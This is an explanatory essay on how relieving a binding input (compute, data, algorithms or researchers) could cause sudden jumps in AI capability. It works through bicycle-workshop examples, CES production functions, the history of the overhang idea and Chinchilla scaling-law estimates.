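# Shifts in the binding constraint as a trigger for sudden AI capability gains

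## What a binding constraint is, and how relieving one could produce a jump

In economics, the binding constraint on a process is the input whose increase would raise output most, because the other inputs are more plentiful than the process can use. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several inputs, and some writers think capability could rise suddenly when the scarcest becomes plentiful. On their account, the other inputs accumulate during the shortage and all become useful at once when it ends. The idea took shape around 2010, in discussions of what would happen if computer hardware kept improving while nobody knew how to write the software for a thinking machine. The idea matters for forecasting because a trend measured while one input was scarce may be a poor guide to what follows.

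The main inputs are compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is the arithmetic that computer chips carry out. Developers use some of it for training runs, in which a model adjusts its internal numbers to fit a large body of examples, and some for experiments, which are research runs that do not produce a released model. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, images and computer code. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure that trains it. A better algorithm reaches a given level of capability with less training compute. Skilled people are the researchers and engineers who devise the algorithms, gather the data and run the experiments. Their work affects a finished model only indirectly, through the algorithms and data they improve.

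### An example with two inputs

Suppose a bicycle workshop receives 40 frames but only 10 pairs of wheels each week. It can build only 10 bicycles a week, so wheels are the binding constraint. The 30 frames left over each week are slack. After ten weeks, 300 unused frames have piled up in the yard. This pile is an overhang, which is slack that has built up over time and that the workshop could use quickly once something else changed.

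If a bicycle workshop has spare frames but too few wheels, another pair of wheels would let it build one more bicycle, but another frame would go unused. Economists call the added output from one more unit of an input its shadow price. A frame's shadow price in this workshop is zero, even if the supplier charges a lot for it.

In the eleventh week a second supplier offers as many wheels as the workshop will take. This increase in the binding input relieves the constraint. (A method that needs less of the scarce input has the same effect. For example, a training procedure that learned as much from half the text would relieve a shortage of text just as doubling the text would.) The workshop uses the 300 frames in the yard and the week's 40 new ones to build 340 bicycles. The next week it builds only 40, because frames have become the binding constraint. Frames now have a positive shadow price,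 and wheels have a shadow price of zero.

The effect is stronger in AI because chips, text and published methods can be reused, while the workshop can use each frame only once. Idle chip time cannot be stored, but once developers find a use for idle chips, those chips supply computation week after week. Relief could therefore raise AI capability to a higher level and keep it there, whereas the workshop gets one exceptional week from its pile of frames.

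### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The inputs are strong complements: they limit each other, so that more of one is worth little without more of the others.
2. While one input binds, slack builds up in the rest.
3. Relief of the binding input comes quickly and by a large factor.
4. Developers can redirect the idle inputs at once.

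Therefore capability rises sharply, until another input binds.

Complementarity does two jobs here. It explains why a shortage of one input holds everything back, and it explains why ending the shortage pays so well. If the inputs were substitutes, able to replace each other, developers would use more of the plentiful input in place of the scarce one, and neither a severe shortage nor a large release would follow. (Economists put a number on this, the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.)

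The amount of slack in the other inputs limits how much relieving a constraint can increase output. A workshop with 11 frames and 10 pairs of wheels can make only one more bicycle, no matter how many extra wheels arrive. Whether the increase looks like a jump also depends on how quickly the constraint is relieved. If a workshop had enough frames and its wheel supplier sent one extra pair each week, output would rise from 10 to 40 over thirty weeks, and no single week would stand out. If the supplier quickly added only a few pairs, output would rise quickly, but only by a few bicycles.

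The premise about redirecting idle inputs is easy to overlook because the example assumes enough mechanics to assemble 340 bicycles in a week. If the mechanics could assemble only 60 a week, with 40 new frames still arriving each week, the workshop would need fifteen weeks to clear the yard. The slack may also be doing less valuable work elsewhere rather than sitting unused. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the output of graphics chips before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 at close to 100 million a year, most of them for video games. Developers could use such chips to train language models because rendering graphics and training models both consist of numerical calculation on a massive scale.

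The four premises describe how a jump could happen, but not when it would happen or how large it would be. The same mechanism could apply whether the constraint is a missing algorithm, a missing kind of data or a shortage of chips.

### How to measure a jump

Whether a gain counts as sudden depends on how fast progress was before it, so the natural way to measure the gain is in years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this measure to look for abrupt advances in the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the development came 95 years early.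 By the same calculation, the workshop's eleventh week, with 340 bicycles instead of the usual 10, put the workshop 33 weeks ahead of its old rate.

The answer depends on which old rate is used. If the workshop had been building 40 bicycles a week before the wheels ran short, its total after eleven weeks, 100 plus 340, is what it would have built at that rate without the shortage. The eleventh week is then a jump relative to the rate during the shortage, but it only catches up with the earlier rate. Similarly, under AI Impacts' rules, a century of no progress followed by all the progress due in that century does not count as a discontinuity. Here, a jump means a gain over the trend that held while the constraint was binding. People who had planned around that trend would be surprised whether or not the gain only made up for lost progress.

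Two further conventions matter for AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts an advance as "moderate" from ten years of progress and "large" from a hundred. Those thresholds suit ship sizes and bridge spans, but much smaller jumps would be dramatic in a field whose trends are only a few years long. A gain of three years in one month would not count as even moderate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes quantities that go from zero to something, since the first unit of anything represents infinitely many years of earlier progress. This exclusion matters for binding constraints because, if an input is wholly missing and nothing can replace it, output is zero until it arrives. The size of the jump in years then has no meaning unless one measures something broader that was already improving.

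### A higher level or a faster rate

Relieving the workshop's constraint raised the total number of bicycles by 340 in a week, and increased later growth from 10 bicycles a week to 40. In AI, a jump in capability and faster growth afterwards can each occur without the other, because some inputs go into the model and others go into research. Compute, data and algorithms determine how capable a model is, while skilled people and experimental compute determine how fast the algorithms improve.

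Suppose an invented index of capability rises 10 points a year. A shortage of data has held models back, and a new source of data adds 30 points to the next model, putting capability three years ahead of trend. If nothing else has changed, capability keeps rising at 10 points a year and stays three years ahead. Now suppose instead that relieving a constraint on research doubles the pace to 20 points a year. There is no visible change on the first day, but after three years capability is 30 points ahead of trend. That is the same lead as in the first case, so a single measurement taken then would not distinguish the two. In the second case, though, the lead keeps growing for as long as the faster pace lasts.

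Both effects can follow from one event. In AI Impacts' study of past technologies, a superconducting material from 1987 was 140 years ahead of the previous trend in maximum superconducting temperature. At about the same time, the yearly gain in that temperature rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

A one-off rise in a model's capability can also lead to faster progress if the better model can do research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems can automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress will speed up as a result even on existing hardware. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the same scenario, with separate parameters for the initial speed-up of software progress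 and the distance to the effective limits of software.

### Where the argument comes from

The earliest developed version of this argument is *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a conference paper by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010). They start from a forecast they attribute to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. On this forecast, computers more powerful than a human brain will be cheap within several decades, and the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics disputed the step from cheap hardware to software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

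The day after the talk, Sandberg set out their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This suggested that the scarce input was algorithmic insight, which more staff could not speed up much. Experiments take time and each depends on the results of the last, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten.

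The consequences depend on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware does, the first human-level AI will need all the computing power a large project can afford. There will be no spare machines to run more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software arrives last, hardware will already have improved beyond what is needed. Suppose a project could afford to run one human-level AI in some year, but the software comes fifteen years later. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, as one version of Moore's law holds, it will have doubled ten times, and the project could run about a thousand copies on the first day for the same budget. Those copies (or fewer, faster ones) could then work on improving AI, so the jump in the amount of machine intelligence could feed an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems build better AI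 systems.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an intelligence explosion would be comparatively gradual if human-level AI arrived early and sharp if it arrived late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, made the same point about speed, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when it is ready may run AIs far faster than human thought.

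People soon applied this reasoning to policy. If overhangs lead to sudden change, one might want to build AI sooner, while the smartest systems still need a large share of the world's computers. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that some people who worried about AI held this view over the past decade. It rejects the view because nobody yet knows how to align such systems with human interests. In his post, Sandberg had considered the opposite remedy, deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want it.

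Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the idea from hardware to other inputs. Bostrom models the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort going into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. An overhang is a reason for recalcitrance to be low just after a system reaches human level. Besides the hardware overhang, he names a content overhang, which is existing material such as the Internet, and an algorithm overhang of ready-made improvements, which he thinks less likely. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The library already existed, and understanding was the missing input. Similarly, he suggests that if one key insight long eludes programmers, its discovery could take AI directly from below human level to far above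 it.

In Bostrom's account, slack can also consist of work that nobody has bothered to do. He discusses whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software, which needs very fine scanning and a lot of computing power. If scanning arrives last, when computing power is already abundant, the engineers may have given little thought to efficiency, leaving easy improvements to make. Another of his examples resembles relieving a constraint but works differently. A system has two ways of solving problems and uses whichever gives the better answer. The general-purpose method improves for a long time with no visible effect, then overtakes the specialised one, and from then on the whole system improves at the general-purpose method's pace. No input was ever in short supply, but an observer who saw only the sudden rise could wrongly infer that one had been missing.

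Bostrom's overhangs raise the level of capability but do not by themselves sustain faster growth. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, calls the hardware and content overhangs "one-off events" and concludes that the case for lasting fast growth has to rest on the effort term of the fraction, which would rise if AI systems began to do the work of improving AI.

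The word has since acquired several meanings. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) stays close to Shulman and Sandberg's usage, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives, and its owners can divert it to that use. If the software arrives before cheap hardware, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a time. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones did. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* warns that many people will misunderstand the phrase, and suggests that the best candidate for a standard meaning is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A world with plenty of chips for running models, but none to spare for a larger training run, has an overhang by AI Impacts'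 definition but not by this last one.

Second Thoughts uses the word even more broadly, for everything that was already available when ChatGPT appeared: factories that could switch to making AI chips, vast amounts of digital text, and office work already done on computers. The essay predicts that this stock of untapped potential will run down over the next few years, and reports that a shortage of computing capacity has already begun.

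## Inputs that complement each other and inputs that replace each other

The argument for sudden gains assumes that AI's inputs are strong complements. Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. A production function gives the maximum output possible from given amounts of the inputs. Four standard functions cover the range from inputs that are useless without each other to inputs that do the same job. The same increase in a scarce input can raise output tenfold under one of these functions and by only 9 percent under another.

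### Four production functions

Take two inputs, in amounts x and z, and call the output Y. The formulas are easiest to compare if the inputs have equal weight and one unit of each yields one unit of output. (The sign ^ means "to the power of".)

| Function | Formula | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (Leontief) | Y = min(x, z) | −∞ | 0 |
| CES | Y = (½x^ρ + ½z^ρ)^(1/ρ) | up to 1 | 1/(1 − ρ) |
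| Cobb-Douglas | Y = x^½ · z^½ | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect substitutes | Y = ½x + ½z | 1 | ∞ |

The Leontief function describes the bicycle workshop, with output equal to the smaller of the two amounts. With perfect substitutes, such as electricity from two power stations, only the total matters. The Cobb-Douglas function lies between these extremes. It multiplies the inputs, so output is zero if either is missing, but enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. If the inputs have equal weight, a 1 percent increase in either raises output by about half a percent, however much of each there is.

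*The Origins of the CES Production Function* (Biddle, 2020) traces the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If one input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the other, firms use about 0.5 percent less of it relative to the other when σ is 0.5, and about 2 percent less when σ is 2. The CES formula is usually written with ρ, which equals 1 − 1/σ. The inputs are complements when ρ is below zero and substitutes when it is above zero.

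The other three functions are special cases of CES. At ρ = 1, the formula is a plain sum. At ρ = 0, it would require dividing by zero, but it approaches Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches zero. As ρ falls toward negative infinity, it approaches the minimum.

Jones (2010) notes in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that statisticians know the CES formula as the power mean, a family of averages. With inputs of 1 and 100, the ordinary average (ρ = 1) is 50.5, the geometric mean (ρ = 0) is 10, the harmonic mean (ρ = −1) is 1.98, and the minimum is 1. The lower ρ is, the more weight the average gives to the smaller number. When inputs are strong complements, output therefore stays close to the level the scarcest input would allow.

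The harmonic mean arises whenever a job has several necessary steps whose resource requirements add up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for an AI training procedure made of two algorithms. If the two have efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their compute requirements add up, overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. For example, if each step takes an hour, making the second instantaneous cuts the total from two hours to one, and further work on that step saves no more time.

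### The ceiling when one input stays fixed

The limit in the two-step example holds for every CES function with ρ below zero. Keep x fixed and let z grow without limit. A negative power of a large number is small, so z^ρ shrinks toward zero and drops out of the formula. Output then approaches

(½x^ρ)^(1/ρ) = x · 2^(−1/ρ),

which is finite. For ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2x, as with the two steps. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling.

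Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI research, where x is compute, z is the thinking done by human or automated researchers, and Y is the pace of software progress. The ceiling is the greatest speed-up that an unlimited supply of researchers could produce with today's chips. The table below gives the ceilings Forethought calculates for several values of ρ. It also shows how much output rises if z doubles or grows a thousandfold, starting from equal amounts of both inputs.

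| ρ | σ | Output if z doubles | Output if z grows 1,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | ×1.33 | ×2.0 | ×2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | ×1.37 | ×3.8 | ×4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | ×1.40 | ×10.4 | ×32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | ×1.41 | ×17.6 | ×1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | ×1.41 | ×31.6 | none |

The column for a doubling shows why ρ is hard to measure. When one input doubles, output rises by a factor of 1.40 in a process with a ceiling of 32 and by a factor of 1.41 in one with no ceiling, so an economist would have to detect that small difference to tell the two apart. Forethought notes that many estimates of ρ come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that nobody has tested the CES formula over the several orders of magnitude that matter for an explosion in AI research. The value of ρ for AI research is disputed.

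These figures also depend on the assumption of equal weights. If the fixed input has weight w instead of ½, the ceiling is x · w^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1 and a weight of one tenth, the fixed input would limit output to a tenfold rise.

### What slack adds to relief

Suppose the scarce input, x, rises from 1 to 10. In one case the other input is 100, so it has a lot of slack. In the other case it is 1, so the inputs start in balance.

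| Function | Output with z = 100 | Gain | Output with z = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 1 → 10 | ×10 | 1 → 1 | ×1 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 1.98 → 18.2 | ×9.2 | 1 → 1.8 | ×1.8 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 10 → 31.6 | ×3.2 | 1 → 3.2 | ×3.2 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 → 55 | ×1.09 | 1 → 5.5 | ×5.5 |

With fixed proportions, relieving the constraint yields a tenfold gain if the other input has slack and no gain if it doesn't. Under Cobb-Douglas, the gain is 3.2-fold either way. With perfect substitutes, slack makes relief less valuable, because nine more units of one input make little difference to a process that already has 100 units of the other. Slack therefore raises the value of relief only when the inputs are complements, so idle chips are evidence of a coming jump only if chips and the missing input cannot replace each other.

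Under CES, the plentiful input never becomes useless, but adding more of it may barely raise output. With ρ = −1 and x at 1, raising z from 100 to 200 increases output by only half a percent, because output is already at 1.98, just under its ceiling of 2. Relieving the constraint by raising x to 10 matters more because it lifts the ceiling to 20, and 100 units of z are enough to take output most of the way there.

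Mild complementarity produces a much smaller gain. With ρ = −0.2 and z at 100, the same tenfold relief of the constraint raises output 4.6-fold, which is closer to the Cobb-Douglas result than to the Leontief one. The argument therefore depends on the inputs being strong complements.

### Why slack never magnifies relief

In the table above, no gain exceeds tenfold. This holds for every production function with constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying all the inputs by some number multiplies output by the same number. The proof needs one more assumption, that extra units of an input never reduce output. (A firm can always leave them unused.)

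Write output as F(x, z) and let x rise tenfold while z stays the same. Compare the result with what would happen if both inputs rose tenfold. The second situation has as much x and more z, so its output is at least as high. By constant returns, its output is exactly ten times the original. Hence

F(10x, z) ≤ F(10x, 10z) = 10 · F(x, z).

The same steps work for any factor and any number of inputs, and for a method that needs only a tenth as much of the scarce input. The bicycle workshop fits the rule. Its output rose 34-fold in the eleventh week because it used 34 times as many pairs of wheels. With the pile of frames available, each extra pair could become a bicycle, but no pair could yield more than one.

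Slack in the other inputs therefore does not cause sudden gains. If the scarce input grows by 20 percent a year and the others stay constant, output grows by at most 20 percent a year, however much of the others is unused. Output jumps only if the scarce input jumps or developers suddenly use it more efficiently.

Even a modest easing of a binding constraint can look large against the old trend if the scarce input had been growing slowly. While one input tightly limits output, output grows only about as fast as that input. If the input had been growing 10 percent a year, a tenfold easing that raises output tenfold would equal about 24 years of progress at the old rate. The same gain would equal a little over three years if the input had been doubling every year.

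### Increasing returns and thresholds

The limit can fail if returns to scale are increasing. Suppose Y = min(x, z)^1.5, so doubling both inputs raises output 2.8-fold. If z is at least ten times x, a tenfold rise in x raises output about 32-fold. More generally, if multiplying all inputs by ten multiplies output by 10^h, a tenfold rise in one input alone can multiply output by up to 10^h.

Ideas are the usual reason for expecting increasing returns. A company can double its output by building and staffing a second, identical factory, without reinventing its methods. If it also improves those methods, output should more than double. Algorithms are ideas in this sense, because developers can run one better algorithm on every chip they own. But increasing returns across all the inputs together do not guarantee that relieving a shortage of any one input has an outsized effect. Effective compute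 is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it, but a tenfold rise in either one alone gives only a tenfold gain.

The limit compares output just before and just after relief, so feedback from AI systems that help build better ones can also carry output past it later. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, growth keeps speeding up, even without more chips or staff, if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by more than 1 percent. A tenfold relief could then lead to a gain much larger than tenfold. Their rough calculation suggests that this feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

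Thresholds are a different kind of exception, because they concern what people count as capability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result. An AI system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. If better training cuts its error rate tenfold, to 1 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time, a more than hundredfold increase. Someone counting finished tasks would see a useless system become useful, even though errors per step improved only in proportion to the easing of the constraint.

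### What an input's share of cost reveals

A production function gives the output from any mix of inputs, but firms choose the mix, and their choices carry information. Suppose the last dollar a laboratory spends on chips adds more to its research than the last dollar it spends on salaries. By moving a dollar from salaries to chips it can get more research for the same money. It can go on doing so until the two are equal. A firm that keeps its costs as low as possible therefore buys inputs until

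(added output from one more unit of x) / (price of x) = (added output from one more unit of z) / (price of z).

Economists call the added output the marginal product, so the rule is that marginal product per dollar must be equal for all inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to estimate something they cannot observe directly, the elasticity of research output to each input. This elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent rise in the input. The derivation takes three steps:

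1. By the rule, each input's price is proportional to its marginal product. Spending on the input, which is price times quantity, is therefore proportional to marginal product times quantity.
2. Under constant returns, marginal product times quantity, added up over all the inputs, equals total output. This is Euler's theorem.
3. An input's share of total cost is therefore its marginal product times its quantity, divided by output. That is the definition of the elasticity.

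If a laboratory spends 70 percent of its research budget on compute and 30 percent on people, then 10 percent more compute should raise its research output by about 7 percent, and 10 percent more people by about 3 percent.

The cost-minimising rule also shows where σ comes from. For the CES function with equal weights, the ratio of the two marginal products is (x/z)^(ρ − 1). Setting this equal to the ratio of prices and solving for x/z gives

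x/z = (price of x / price of z)^(−σ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose the price of chips halves relative to salaries. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times as many chips per researcher, and chips take a smaller share of the budget because their price fell further than their use rose. If σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the shares stay the same. If σ is 2, firms use four times as many chips per researcher, and chips take a larger share. So when inputs are complements, spending concentrates on whichever inputs stay scarce and expensive.

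Extreme slack is therefore unlikely in a well-run firm. In the example with 1 unit of x, 100 units of z and ρ = −1, the elasticity of output to x is 0.99. A firm would freely choose that mix only if a unit of x cost 10,000 times as much as a unit of z. If x were relatively cheaper than that, the firm would do better to buy more x and less z. A large imbalance thus suggests very lopsided prices, a mistake, or a shortage that money cannot quickly fix, such as a missing idea.

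If the shortage is of that last kind, spending is a poor guide to which input is the binding constraint. A laboratory may spend almost nothing on an insight that nobody has had, yet the insight's shadow price may be enormous. Cunningham and colleagues also accept that firms may misjudge their needs, in which case cost shares reflect what a firm believes about its marginal products. With strictly fixed proportions, the rule fails. When frames and wheels are in balance, adding a frame produces no extra bicycles but removing one means one fewer bicycle, so a frame has no single marginal product for its price to match.

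### Weakest links and strongest links

When inputs are complements, a failure in one can ruin the rest. Economists call this "weakest link" production. Jones borrows the standard example from the economist Michael Kremer, in which the failure of a single inexpensive rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* and killed its crew of seven. Jones adds that instructions for making socks are of little use to a factory owner in a poor country who cannot import knitting machines, get spare parts or thread, rely on the electricity supply, or find buyers. He warns, though, that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than expected because firms find ways to substitute.

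Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to tasks. In their model, people or machines can perform each task, so the two are substitutes within it, but the tasks themselves are complements. If every task but one were done in infinite quantity, total output would equal the amount of the remaining task. (Their formula leaves out the weights of ½, which is why their ceiling is x while the one given earlier for ρ = −1 is 2x. For two inputs at ρ = −1, the ceiling is twice the balanced output in both versions.)

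Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how productivity would have grown if American private businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical pace. They estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines alone would have achieved little, because the tasks still done by people would have held output back. The figure depends on which tasks were automated in which year. They determined this by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call heroic, and they describe the draft as preliminary.

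*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example closer to research. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that large gains from AI will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

In "strongest link" production, the opposite case, output equals the largest of several contributions: Y = max(x, z). The power mean approaches this as ρ rises without limit. Bostrom's system with two ways of solving problems works like this.

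Forethought argues that AI research may be closer to this pattern than the CES function suggests. If compute for large experiments runs short, researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, build better software around existing models, or use models to produce their own training data. On this view, only one of these routes has to work, so a shortage of compute stops progress only if every route needs the missing compute.

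The two patterns can hold at once. Each route may have its own weak links, while researchers can choose between routes. Output is then the maximum, across routes, of what each route's scarcest input allows. How much a shortage limits output depends on how many routes researchers know and how differently those routes use the scarce input.

### Why substitution is easier in the long run

Inputs can become easier to substitute over time, because people can discover new ways to produce things. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, starts from conflicting evidence on labour and capital (equipment and buildings). Studies typically find an elasticity of substitution below 1, though he calls the results inconclusive. Yet steady growth alongside falling equipment prices seems to require an elasticity of exactly 1. He proposes that the elasticity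 is below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run.

One explanation is that a company can choose how many operators a machine will need before building it, but can't change the number afterwards. If labour then becomes scarce, the company can do little with its old machines and can adapt only as it replaces them. Economists call such capital "putty-clay", comparing it to soft putty that hardens into clay.

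In Jones's own explanation, each production technique is an idea, a recipe that suits one mix of inputs. Suppose a firm knows a technique that uses one machine per worker and makes 10 units of output per worker. Giving each worker four machines leaves output at 10, because the technique can't use the other three. Later, someone discovers a technique that uses four machines per worker to make 20 units, and then another that uses nine to make 30. Each technique has fixed proportions, but a firm that knows all three can raise output by switching techniques as it adds machines. Its output per worker then follows the square root of the number of machines per worker, which is a Cobb-Douglas relation.

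Discoveries won't necessarily line up so neatly. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, works out when they would. He describes each technique by two numbers, how productive it makes labour and how productive it makes capital. Researchers draw these numbers at random, and firms use the best technique for the inputs they have. If the two numbers are independent and both follow Pareto distributions, the result across all techniques is Cobb-Douglas on average, even though no single technique allows substitution.

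A Pareto distribution has a long upper tail, which Jones explains by comparing incomes with heights. When someone breaks the record for height, the chance that they beat it by more than 5 percent shrinks as the record rises, whereas for income that chance stays about the same. His result requires ideas to resemble incomes in this way. Patents give some support, since a Pareto distribution fits the values of the most valuable ones well, but a distribution with a thinner tail seems to fit the full range better.

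He also checks the result by simulation, with an average of 500 techniques per run. This time each technique allows a little substitution (ρ = −1). Across 1,000 runs, a 1 percent rise in capital per worker goes with a 0.325 percent rise in output, close to the 0.333 percent the theory predicts.

Scarce inputs are easier to replace in the long run than in the short run, which complicates the argument for sudden gains. An overhang takes time to build up, and developers can use that time to look for techniques that need less of the scarce input. The longer a shortage lasts, the less it may limit output, and the smaller the gain may be when it ends. The argument is stronger when every known technique needs the scarce input and the search for alternatives fails for years.

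The reverse problem arises when a shortage ends. By then, developers have techniques suited to scarcity, which may not benefit much from a sudden abundance of the scarce input. Output would rise somewhat at once, then further when developers found techniques suited to the new mix of inputs.

How long it takes to reorganise work around an abundant input depends on how fast people or machines can find new techniques. Forethought suggests that a very large number of fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise AI research in this way within days or weeks, whereas an economy would need years. But finding techniques is itself research, and if it requires experiments when compute for them is scarce, the shortage will delay the reorganisation too.

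A new technique can also relieve a shortage. In the simulation from Jones's 2003 draft, an economy keeps adding capital while using the same technique, and each addition raises output by less than the last. When the economy switches to a technique that suits its larger stock of capital, output jumps because the capital that had been adding little becomes productive. These jumps recur throughout the simulated century, but research produces new techniques at a steadily rising rate, so no shortage lasts long enough to cause a large break in the trend. Output per worker grows by an average of 1.92 percent a year.

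## How model size, data, compute and algorithms combine in a trained model

Researchers have directly measured the production function for one part of AI development, the training of language models. They train hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record how well each predicts new text, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Because the formula's inputs are model size and data, its exponents show how easily one can replace the other.

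### The Chinchilla law

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

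The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at the laboratory DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants (A here has nothing to do with algorithmic efficiency). E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token.

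The first estimates of the constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the law.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

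Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. They also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods in the original study. B remains very uncertain, with a standard error more than half its size, but the exponents have standard errors of only 0.02.

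### How far model size can stand in for text

The corrected exponents are so close that one can treat them as equal. Writing α for both and moving E to the left gives

L − E = A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−α).

Now define Y as (L − E)^(−1/α). Y rises as the loss falls, so it is only a relabelling of the loss, and every combination of N and D with the same loss has the same Y. The law becomes

Y = (A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−α))^(−1/α),

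which is a CES function with ρ = −α. The elasticity of substitution is therefore σ = 1/(1 + α), or about 0.74 for an exponent of 0.35. If the exponents differ, σ varies with the mix but stays between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). That range is 0.73 to 0.74 for the corrected constants and 0.75 to 0.78 for the original ones.

Model size and data are thus weak complements. A developer can make up for missing text with a bigger model, but only up to a point. As N grows without limit, the second term of the law disappears and the loss approaches a floor of E + B/D^β, which is 1.892 for 1.4 trillion tokens.

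The floor also limits what compute can achieve when text is scarce. The table starts from a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is close to the best division of its compute under the corrected constants. It compares a run that spends all further compute on parameters, with the text held fixed, to one that divides its compute well between parameters and text.

| Rise in compute, text fixed | Rise in well-divided compute that gives the same loss |
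|---|---|
| ×10 | ×6.6 |
| ×100 | ×20 |
| ×1,000 | ×36 |
| unlimited | ×61 |

The first tenfold increase in compute loses only a third of its value. After a hundredfold increase, four fifths of the compute is slack. Ten times as much text would put that slack to use, improving the model as much as a fivefold increase in effective compute would. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would take a little over three years, and the gain from the added text would equal about 1.7 years of progress at the average rate during the shortage. The calculation leaves out better algorithms and repeated use of the same text, which would both ease the shortage.

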